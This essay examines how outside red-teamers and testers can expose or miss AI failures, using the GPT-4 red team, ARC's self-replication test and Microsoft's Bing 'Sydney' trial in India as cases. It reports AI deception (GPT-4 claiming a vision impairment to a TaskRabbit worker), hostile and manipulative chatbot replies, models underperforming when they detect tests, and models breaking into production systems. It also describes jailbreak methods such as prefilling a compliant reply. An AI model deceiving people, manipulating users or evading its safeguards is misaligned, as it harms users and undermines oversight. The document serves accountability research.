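# External red-teamers, testers and early-access partners as witnesses to AI failures

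## Who sees an AI model before release, and what a witness needs

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often let outsiders use a new model before its public release. Some are experts whom the company hires to make the model misbehave. Some work for research groups or government institutes that measure what it can do, and others are artists or business customers who want to make something with it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessors bring independent methods, specialised expertise and a fresh perspective.

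Anyone outside the company who has used an unreleased model has seen how it behaves, and could be a witness if it behaves badly. How far this restrains a company that would rather keep a failure quiet depends on what the outsider gets to see and what happens when they try to talk about it.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how a model is developed. Developers first collect and clean the data. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and gives the model its general knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternates this with tests until the results look right. The developer then adds the parts around the model, such as a chat window and filters, and finally deploys it. Deployment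 can be internal (for the company's own staff) or external (for customers and the public). Throughout this process, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. An outsider typically tests one checkpoint through an interface that takes requests and returns answers, and sees nothing else of the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders rarely get access to a model more than a few weeks before launch. By July 2026, some testers had only days instead of the weeks they used to get, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The company's own staff may have been using the model for some time before outsiders get access. OpenAI has acknowledged that outsiders finished their safety tests of GPT-5.5 only after many teams inside the company had the model for normal use. Meta reported the opposite order for its own model.

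The timing of testing matters because a model can do damage before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal safety tests broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group Apollo Research argued in September that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing at launch also misses models that a developer uses internally but has not released.

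The *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, covered nine leading developers. Four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) named outsiders who had tested their flagship model before release. Z.ai, a Chinese company, said it had commissioned no such tests. The Institute found no public mention of any by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and no specifics in xAI's documentation. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards) and found that 68 per cent were internal.

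### The outsiders and what they want

External red-teamers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Their main advantage over a standard test is that they can adapt to whatever the model does. The developer pays them, sometimes by result. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first "universal jailbreak" of GPT-5.5, meaning a way past the safeguards that worked on all five of its biology questions. The bounty rewarded finding a failure but not publishing it, and a confidentiality agreement covered all the findings. Other hired experts probe the model without attacking it. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version that answers any request, however harmful, and asked them to judge how much it would help a novice with a biological scenario they had devised themselves.

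Outside assessors are organisations that evaluate models or safety claims by their own methods, and they tend to get more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what the company supplied for GPT-5: early checkpoints, some of its own test results, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several groups, the model's written reasoning. Three assessors matter most for what follows. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a hidden aim. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds automated tools that developers and governments use to examine AI systems.

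Their finances differ. METR has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing this access as an example. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, with a separate team to build products for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and says that some decline the money and that no payment depends on the result. When the Future of Life Institute asked about independence, OpenAI listed METR and two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. The list did not include Apollo Research, the cybersecurity firm Irregular, or SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

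But money may matter less to testers than being invited to test again. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side."

That applies to governments too, though less strongly. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded and can bring in classified expertise. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But according to OpenAI, some government testers prefer to keep their full findings out of public view.

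Early-access partners are businesses, reviewers and artists who receive an unreleased model to build with, try out or publicise. They usually want it to succeed. A business may be planning a product on it, and an artist gets a new tool and perhaps an audience. The developer gets feedback and advertising, and may offer no payment beyond access. Nobody asks these partners to look for danger, but they use the model for real work, and some faults show up only there. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models researchers had tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

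The newest arrangement puts the assessor inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded assessors as having employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, typically in its own offices. METR piloted this at Anthropic in March 2026 with one person for three weeks. An embedded assessor can see failures in how a company runs its models, which no one can find by sending the model questions. But the assessor also depends even more on the company's goodwill, at least where the company can end the arrangement.

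### Secrecy and concealment

OpenAI's outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them from sharing information the company treats as confidential. OpenAI also has a right of pre-publication review, which means it must approve what they write about an unreleased model before they publish it. Other developers may also ask for passages to be redacted from the public version of a report.

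A company may have reasons for confidentiality other than hiding failures. A rival would profit from knowing what an unreleased model can do. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer finds a defence, and a transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen may always be dangerous.

Concealment is narrower and means knowingly keeping a significant failure from people who would act on it. A company that never ran the relevant test may be negligent, but it has no result to conceal. A company that tells the affected firms about a software flaw at once, and the public only after the repair, has not concealed the flaw, because the people who needed to act could do so. But a company has concealed a failure if it knows its model gives serious help with weapons and tells customers and regulators that it found nothing of concern, even if every detail it held back was properly confidential.

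From outside, justified secrecy and self-serving secrecy look alike. Bengio and colleagues make this point about training data, where withholding information can protect intellectual property and security but can also hide the use of unlicensed material. A fair rule of thumb is to ask whether the company is withholding the details or the fact itself. A company can report that a model helped experts with a dangerous task without publishing the help it gave. The rule is imperfect because sometimes the fact alone is a clue. For example, attackers who learn that a model has broken a particular program know where to look. Charnock and colleagues propose a workable safeguard for such cases. The developer may redact sensitive information, but the assessor keeps editorial control, so that findings aren't removed merely because they are unfavourable. The assessor also tells readers whether the redactions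 affect the conclusions.

### Five conditions for a useful witness

An outsider can act as a check on concealment only if they encounter the failure, recognise it as one, and are both free and willing to speak about it. Someone with the power to act must also believe them.

Testers need time and access to encounter a failure, and both are limited. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, and hit the cap before they can run a large evaluation. The model may also change after testing. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety evaluations, and that the summary in the model's documentation did not mention them. Small changes are probably harmless in most cases, but outsiders cannot check.

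Failures can be hard to recognize because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and can perform below their ability when they do. A model's written reasoning can reveal deliberate underperformance that its answers alone would not, so access to it matters. Testers' expertise also matters, since a biologist will notice a correct step in a dangerous procedure that a film-maker would miss. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly if testers had little access or few resources.

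A witness's freedom to speak depends mostly on the contract. The terms can be looser once a model is public. OpenAI, for example, lets assessors publish tests of a released model without its approval, so a witness may be able to reproduce the failure in that model and describe it freely. This won't work if the company has since fixed the fault or never releases the model.

A witness must also be willing to use that freedom. Someone who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften a finding, or to raise it only in private. An organisation that raises money by warning of danger, on the other hand, gains from an alarming result, and the developer may gain too. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that finding a dangerous skill in a model also shows that the model is capable, and that developers choose which findings to feature in their system cards. If so, the outsiders'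 most striking published results may be a poor sign of candour, because a model that is too good at hacking makes better advertising than one that is unreliable or that the company failed to monitor.

Finally, a witness needs to be believed by someone who can act, such as the company's safety staff or board, a customer, or a regulator. The developer can reply that the witness tested an old checkpoint and that the problem is gone. This is often a good answer, but it is very hard to refute for a witness who no longer has access and whose evidence is confidential.

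An outsider needs all five of these conditions to succeed as a witness. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest. A single outsider then succeeds with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If ten outsiders succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84 per cent. However, their failures may be linked, because they may well have tested the same checkpoint in the same short window under much the same contract. If one shared contract decides whether all ten may speak, the chance drops to about two in three, and adding more testers cannot raise it above 70 per cent.

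### Deterrence, and the silent cases

A witness can have an effect without saying anything, because a company that expects an outsider to talk may disclose the failure first. If the company thinks exposure would do it ten times as much harm as an early admission, it has reason to admit the failure once it puts the chance of exposure above one in ten. So even a small chance that all five conditions hold can be enough to prompt disclosure.

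There is little direct evidence for this deterrent effect. The closest is an observation by Charnock and colleagues that developers may fear embedded assessors will uncover improprieties and so create legal or reputational risks. That fear could make a company more candid, but since most outside testing is voluntary, it could equally lead the company to narrow the access, tighten the contract or invite nobody. And when a system card does admit a serious fault, readers cannot tell whether the company disclosed it out of honesty or because it might leak.

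The public record is also biased because it includes only testers who spoke publicly, leaked information or had their reports approved by a company. It omits testers who saw something alarming but kept to an NDA. It also usually omits those who reported a fault privately and saw the company fix it before launch, which is how the system should work. The record therefore lacks both the worst outcomes and many of the best, in unknown proportions. Known cases can show how a particular witness was heard, or which condition failed, but counting them can't show how often companies conceal failures.

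## The GPT-4 red team of 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Before the release, it invited more than 50 outside experts to look for the model's faults, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. OpenAI asked them to probe the model, attack it as a malicious user might and give general feedback. It ran several rounds of testing, adding safeguards as it went. Most of the testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI admitted that how it chose them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

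Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of these testers for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*. She reports that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

### What the testers found

The most alarming result came from Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester. He told Murgia that GPT-4, at his prompting, had proposed a compound that might work as a chemical weapon. Once he had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it also found somewhere to have the compound made. In the system card, OpenAI describes a similar exercise that starts from a harmless leukaemia drug, and adds that someone could repeat it with dangerous compounds. It also states that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The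 two accounts may be compatible, since suggesting a compound on paper falls well short of engineering one, and White had given the model extra tools. Still, someone who read only the system card would probably have been less worried than someone who also read White's interview.

Other testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines as a source of information about weapons. GPT-4 shortened their research, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But it was also often vague or wrong, particularly when they wanted long, multi-step instructions. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them. It was better at deception, and could draft realistic fraudulent emails if the tester supplied background on the target.

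Several testers tested the model for prejudice. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, told Murgia that the model showed overt stereotypes about marginalised communities even in its later versions, and that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, also got prejudiced answers about particular groups.

Even so, many interviewees thought OpenAI had done a rigorous safety assessment. Lauren Kahn, who studied how GPT-4 might help with a cyberattack on military systems, had not expected its instructions to be so detailed, but she and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer over time. The sharper criticism was about plug-ins, which OpenAI had just launched to let the chatbot act through other companies' services. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted much more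 robust evaluations before AI had that kind of internet access.

The interviews appeared on 14 April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release. OpenAI had already described most of these faults, so the interviews added detail but did not force the disclosure. Murgia writes that the findings allowed OpenAI to ensure such results would not appear in the public version. OpenAI claimed less, calling its safeguards "limited" and "brittle in some cases".

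### Nathan Labenz's account

Nathan Labenz, one of Murgia's interviewees, did not tell his story in public until that November. He co-founded Waymark, a small company that makes video adverts with AI and was a customer of OpenAI. He gave his account in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and on the podcast he co-hosts. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, then rebroadcast much of the episode with a long interview.

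Labenz began as an early-access partner when OpenAI gave Waymark a preview of GPT-4 in August 2022. Within days, he preferred asking the model medical questions to finding a doctor. The OpenAI employee who interviewed him about the preview didn't seem to grasp how strong the model was. He asked to join any safety review that existed, and OpenAI let him into the red team. He then dropped his other work and tested the model unpaid for two months. By his own count he worked 80 hours a week, which comes to more than 600 hours, far above the range Murgia reports.

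He was critical of the programme. He writes that it had about 30 participants, that only half were active, and that most had little skill at getting good results from a language model. When one of them reported that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3, he assumed the tester was using it badly. OpenAI's staff gave little direction. His figure of 30 is well below OpenAI's count of more than 50, possibly because recruitment continued after he left.

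The first version Labenz tested refused nothing, because in post-training OpenAI had so far rewarded it only for answers that people rated as helpful. Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, and he pushed the model over several rounds of conversation. It eventually suggested assassinating leading people in the field, and gave names and reasons. OpenAI told him it would not release the model in this form, but would not tell him when it planned to launch or how well controlled the model would have to be by then.

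OpenAI labelled the next version "safety" and expected it to refuse every unsafe category of request. When Labenz asked it how to kill as many people as possible, it refused. But when he also wrote the first few words of a cheerful reply for it to continue, it answered. Every similar method he tried also worked within minutes. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff replied that they could not reproduce it and asked whether he was using the new version, so he sent them screenshots.

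Despite all this, Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch. He thought GPT-4 was too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe and would do far more good than harm. He was worried about the next model, because the abilities of these systems seemed to be growing much faster than OpenAI's control over them. He asked whether OpenAI had a plan for that, and the staff said it did but that they couldn't share it. When he told them he might have to take his concerns to someone more senior, he remembers them neither encouraging nor forbidding it.

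Labenz consulted a few friends who worked on AI safety. They advised him to approach a board member of the non-profit that governed OpenAI, and not to go outside the company yet. The board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard it was good, but had never used it. This astonished Labenz, who had been using it for two months as a customer. He urged the board member to try the model and to look into the gap between its abilities and its safeguards, and the member agreed to investigate.

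Soon afterwards the staff who ran the red team removed Labenz from the programme in a video meeting for talking to people outside the company. Another red-teamer had reported him, apparently fearing that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. The board member then wrote that they had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and would deal with the matter internally. Labenz thought about going to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait.

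Events in the following months changed his mind about OpenAI. That autumn the company launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a weaker model. Users broke its safeguards on the first day, but the safeguards were still far better than anything he had seen on the red team. He told 80,000 Hours that during the project he had feared a "negligent level of effort", but no longer thought so.

Labenz had discussed his red-team testing publicly before November 2023, first in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* and again in May 2023 in the Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4, and Potential Dangers*. He held back the meeting with the board member and his removal from the red team. On 17 November the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently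 candid" with it. Labenz recorded the rest of his story four days later, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

### How much of it others confirm

OpenAI thanks Labenz by name in the system card, along with 40 other testers. The card confirms how the first version behaved by printing its answers to a series of harmful requests, including one about killing many people cheaply, next to the released version's refusals. It also confirms that testers used versions with unfinished safeguards, but does not describe how badly any of them failed.

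Nobody has publicly confirmed the rest of Labenz's account, which covers the failure of the "safety" version, what the staff told him, the conversation with the board member and the reason for his removal. He keeps everyone anonymous, so his account is hard to check. He also warns that he has gone over the board conversation so often that his memory of it may be somewhat corrupted. His essay and podcast differ slightly on the "safety" version. In the essay it simply fails the question about killing people, while on the podcast it refuses at first and answers only after the trick.

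OpenAI does not seem to have answered him publicly. The closest it came was a response to someone else, Helen Toner, who sat on the board that dismissed Altman. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that its members learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, she also said he often gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, said the company was disappointed that she kept revisiting these issues, and pointed to an independent review of the dismissal.

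Toner's remarks make it more plausible that a board member knew little about GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022. They do not corroborate Labenz's account, because the reported remarks are not about the red team and she had her own decision to defend. His story also should not be taken as the explanation for Altman's dismissal, because Labenz himself doubts that it was, and 80,000 Hours introduced his interview with a warning that almost every party denied the dispute was about a specific disagreement over safety.

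### What the Alignment Research Center could not test

Another group of outsiders, the ARC Evals team at the Alignment Research Center, had a narrower job. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, that is, copy itself to a new server, earn the money to pay for the server and keep running without human help. Elizabeth Barnes, who had previously worked at OpenAI, led the team, which later became METR.

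ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then set tasks that a self-replicating model would need to do, such as tricking a particular person with a fraudulent message, setting up another language model on a server, or hiring people online for small jobs. In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself.

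OpenAI disclosed two large gaps in this test. First, ARC could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a task. Barnes explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* in June 2023 that this matters because developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a model may say it can't do something when it can. Second, ARC never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions' ability to replicate.

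Barnes says that ARC staff sometimes chose the most promising of several actions the model proposed, or corrected facts it had invented. They had no good way to connect it to the internet, so a person carried out its browsing instructions. GPT-4 was therefore less independent in the CAPTCHA episode than the story alone suggests. The model's failure to replicate itself is more reassuring because it had this help. But nobody knows what ARC would have found with fine-tuning and the final model, and OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both.

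ARC did not claim to have certified anything. In 2023, ARC Evals stated on its website that it had not yet completed an evaluation of any AI model that it considered authoritative. Its first report on this kind of test called the work a pilot study, and METR later stated that it had held no formal auditing role. Asked about redactions in METR's report on GPT-5, a much later OpenAI model, METR staff member Sato wrote that the report was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". Anyone who cites the 2022 test as proof that an independent auditor cleared GPT-4 is therefore claiming more than either ARC or OpenAI did.

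### Which of the five conditions held

The testers certainly encountered failures. The early versions failed so readily, at least on harmful requests, that noticing it took little skill. The testers were in a weaker position to know about the released product, because ARC never had access to it and Labenz had left more than four months before it came out.

Judging what the failures meant was harder. Labenz thought some of his colleagues badly underrated the model, and he himself underrated OpenAI's efforts, partly because the company told its testers so little. For example, he did not know that Microsoft was also studying GPT-4, and writes that he would probably have worked much less hard if he had. If he had gone to a newspaper in October 2022, he would have accused OpenAI of something close to negligence, and would have had to retract much of it within a year. This is a good argument both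 for keeping early tests confidential and for telling testers more. Labenz raised the latter with OpenAI, and says the staff agreed to do some things differently.

Before release, testers had almost no freedom to speak. OpenAI had respectable reasons for this. Labenz had described the abilities of an unreleased product to several outsiders before he reached the board, and most companies would remove a tester for that. The colleague who reported him also had a point about the race between developers. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters about the same danger, and they predicted that quieter publicity would reduce it. But Labenz had already raised his concerns with the staff, and he describes no approved way to take them to the board, which would leave a tester in his position to either drop the matter or break the rules.

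After GPT-4's release the testers were free to talk, but they were not always willing to. During the red-team project, Labenz had written a prompt that told the model to trick someone into revealing personal information and made the criminal purpose explicit. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. Labenz says his prompt nevertheless worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023, when a new version refused the blatant wording but still accepted a subtler one. He reported the problem to OpenAI after each update. Anyone could have tried the prompt on the public model, but he kept quiet publicly, partly to avoid advertising a crime and partly, he admits, because he feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website.

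The board member took Labenz seriously at first, then stopped talking to him because OpenAI's staff said he was indiscreet. He may have been, but that had no bearing on whether the safeguards worked. The board member promised to look into the matter, but Labenz never found out whether that happened.

None of this shows that OpenAI hid GPT-4's failures from the public. It published the early version's harmful answers, the limits of ARC's test and examples of tricks that still worked on the released model. It also spent six months on safety research and testing before launch, and reported that GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5. It published the forecasters' view that a further six months' delay would help to slow the race, although it launched anyway. The system card leaves out the failed "safety" version, but this is not a serious omission, because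 that version was an unfinished safeguard that failed in testing and OpenAI never sold it.

It is less clear what OpenAI told its board. If Labenz remembers correctly, a member of the board, which had the power to dismiss the chief executive, had not tried the company's most important product, and heard from an unpaid tester how weak its safeguards were. Perhaps management had kept information from the board, or perhaps the board member had not been curious enough to ask for access. Labenz blames both management and the board member, but only management's conduct could amount to concealment.

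## The trial of Microsoft's Bing chatbot before its launch

In the autumn of 2022, while OpenAI's red team was testing GPT-4 in confidence, some ordinary users in India came across a chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. No report suggests that they had signed anything. When the chatbot insulted them, a few complained on a public Microsoft forum. Microsoft launched its new Bing in February 2023, and within days the chatbot was insulting people in the United States as well.

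Microsoft and OpenAI could also observe each other. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and received GPT-4 months before its release, which made it an early-access partner with far more influence than the businesses that usually get previews. OpenAI knew how unfinished the model was when Microsoft built it into Bing.

### How the trial worked

Warren, in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*, traces the chatbot back to simple programs that Microsoft put into Bing in 2017. Microsoft later replaced them with a single chatbot, codenamed Sydney, which began answering some users in late 2020, with a notice that the chat was experimental. The trial was obscure, but "secretly" in Warren's title is too strong. A forum member called TheShaunSaw (2021) started a public discussion of it, *New experimental AI-Powered chatbot on Bing*, and another member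 replied that it was available only in certain regions. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, later said these were mostly India and Indonesia.

Warren's sources said that Sydney had far less personality until late 2022. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI had given Microsoft its next model, which Microsoft combined with Bing's search index to make the new Bing. In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4. People disputed whether the users in India had also been talking to GPT-4. If they had, they were complaining about something very close to the product Microsoft was about to launch.

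### The complaints

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude after being compared with a robot called Sofia. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes the replies Gupta posted. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that this was useless because "No one will listen to you or believe you." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it suggested that Gupta was "delusional or paranoid". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from the thread, in which the chatbot rejected all feedback and said, "I am perfect and superior."

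*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes another user, who wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". On 5 December, another user described a different fault. According to Futurism, the chatbot had insisted that Elon Musk did not own Twitter, which he had bought in October, and accused the user of spreading disinformation.

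A customer service representative replied on the forum. "I'm not quite sure I understand your post," she wrote, and asked whether it was about Bing. Apparently nobody had told her about the trial. There is no sign that she passed the complaint on.

The thread warrants some caution because Mollman could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were genuine. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* also notes that Gupta had sworn at the chatbot and grown more aggressive as the exchange went on. But users of a public search engine will sometimes swear at it, so a chatbot that responds this way is not ready for public use.

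### How closely the launched Bing matched

Willison's blog also records an early user of the new Bing who asked about a film showing in cinemas. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the film had not come out, and told the user to admit being wrong. The error is much like the one about Twitter, and the chatbot showed the same hostility that Gupta had met.

*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, in The New York Times, describes the most famous conversation. The chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to break its rules and become human, said it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. The press reports of the trial mention nothing like this. Someone who had read the forum in December could have predicted the arguments and insults, but probably not the declaration of love.

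Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited users to five questions per session. Gupta's trouble had also come in a long exchange, as Windows Central noted, so Microsoft could have found the same remedy before the launch.

Microsoft's executives spoke as if the problem were new. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but Microsoft had also tested the chatbot outside the lab. On 19 February Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and other risks. The next day Ben Schmidt, of the information cartography company Nomic, posted a link to Gupta's complaint. The AI researcher Gary Marcus publicised it in *What did they know, and when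 did they know it?*, and newspapers then covered it. According to Matsakis, Parakhin then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

### OpenAI's warning

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, because it would take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and bizarre answers (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*).

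Microsoft went ahead with the launch. Warren's sources said that it moved the announcement of the new Bing forward by a couple of weeks, from late February, to counter Google's rival chatbot, Bard. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing, said there had not been time to remove the name Sydney from the system. Some Microsoft staff wanted to wait and learn from how people used ChatGPT, according to Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*.

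OpenAI's warning is known only from one newspaper's report, which relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter", according to an article republished by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team. They spoke after the launch had gone wrong, when it suited OpenAI to be seen as having given good advice. OpenAI also had its own chatbot to promote, so a slower release of Bing's would have helped it commercially. But the advice was sound whatever the motive, and it described faults that users in India had already reported.

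OpenAI understood the problem but did not warn the people who were about to use the new Bing. The users who spoke openly about it had no influence. A supplier normally takes a fault to its customer first, and OpenAI may have thought a private warning was enough. It also had strong commercial reasons to keep the matter private, because Microsoft was its main backer and a public warning would have damaged confidence in a model that OpenAI itself was about to release. Nobody has shown that these interests determined OpenAI's decision.

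### The test in India and the joint safety board

Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. Several former OpenAI insiders say that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, made the claim publicly in June 2024 in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. He said he had been told that the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that the board then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied the claim. He said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

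Microsoft's denial weakened Kokotajlo's story. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said readers hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed. It noted that the story was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. This judgement was reasonable on the evidence available that week, since Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him and Microsoft was in a position to know.

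Later evidence favours Kokotajlo on the central point. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyers called her, but her evidence was not especially helpful to them. She said the model itself posed no huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent for more powerful ones. The jury rejected Musk's suit, but the verdict does not settle what happened in India, because the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

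Microsoft has also changed its account. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation of April 2026 and adds that Microsoft has since confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. This is a second-hand report that does not quote Microsoft, and the date of the confirmation is uncertain. If the report is right, the confirmation is the best evidence, because Microsoft had nothing to gain by contradicting its own spokesman. The former insiders are weaker as separate witnesses, because most had fallen out with OpenAI's management and some may have been repeating the same story to different reporters.

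How OpenAI's board learned of the test is less certain. Madhyamam reports that one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. The journalist Keach Hagey gives a similar account in a book. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt, adds that Altman told the board that the joint safety body had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

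Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff knew of the plan and its leaders did not know that Microsoft had gone ahead. The charge that Altman withheld the news from the board holds only if he had heard it by the time of the meeting. Either way, McCauley learned the news by chance, much as a director had received another warning about GPT-4 through Labenz that autumn.

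### Ordinary bugs or concealment?

Microsoft may instead have treated the complaints as ordinary bugs, or never noticed them, and hidden nothing. Large companies receive huge numbers of complaints, and a puzzled reply from customer service is poor evidence of deliberate concealment. Microsoft also left Gupta's thread on its own website, where Schmidt found it three months later. A company trying to hide the complaint would presumably have deleted it. Parakhin named the test markets when someone asked, and corrected himself when the thread came to light.

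The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* argues that Microsoft knew about the bot's flaws from testing it in India and Indonesia, and launched it anyway. The complaints on Microsoft's forum fit this explanation well, but they do not prove that anyone responsible for the product read them. Windows Central more accurately wrote that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it. Ignorance would also have been negligent, because a trial is meant to find out what users experience, and Microsoft already knew how badly a public chatbot can behave. In 2016 it had withdrawn Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day because of its racist and sexist messages.

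Kokotajlo's account is the main reason to doubt the innocent explanation. If the safety board learned of the test from reports of strange behaviour before the launch, then people with the authority to object had heard about the problem. Parakhin's claim of "zero negative feedback" would then be wrong about more than a few forum posts, even if he believed it. Nobody has established who wrote those reports, when the board received them, or whether they included the forum posts.

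The explanation accounts less well for the missing approval. In 2022 Microsoft had a good reason not to announce that it was trying out an unreleased OpenAI model, since competitors would have wanted to know. That reason no longer applied by June 2024, when GPT-4 had been public for more than a year, but Shaw still denied the test. He may have passed on wrong information in good faith, but his denial led readers to discount a claim that was probably true.

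The two disclosures also took very different lengths of time. Gupta's complaint had a date and a web address, so once the launch gave people a reason to look for it, Schmidt could disprove Parakhin's statement in a day. The evidence about the safety board was inside two companies. About a year and a half passed before anyone made the claim publicly, and nearly two more years passed before a witness repeated it under oath.

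## The Sora leak of November 2024

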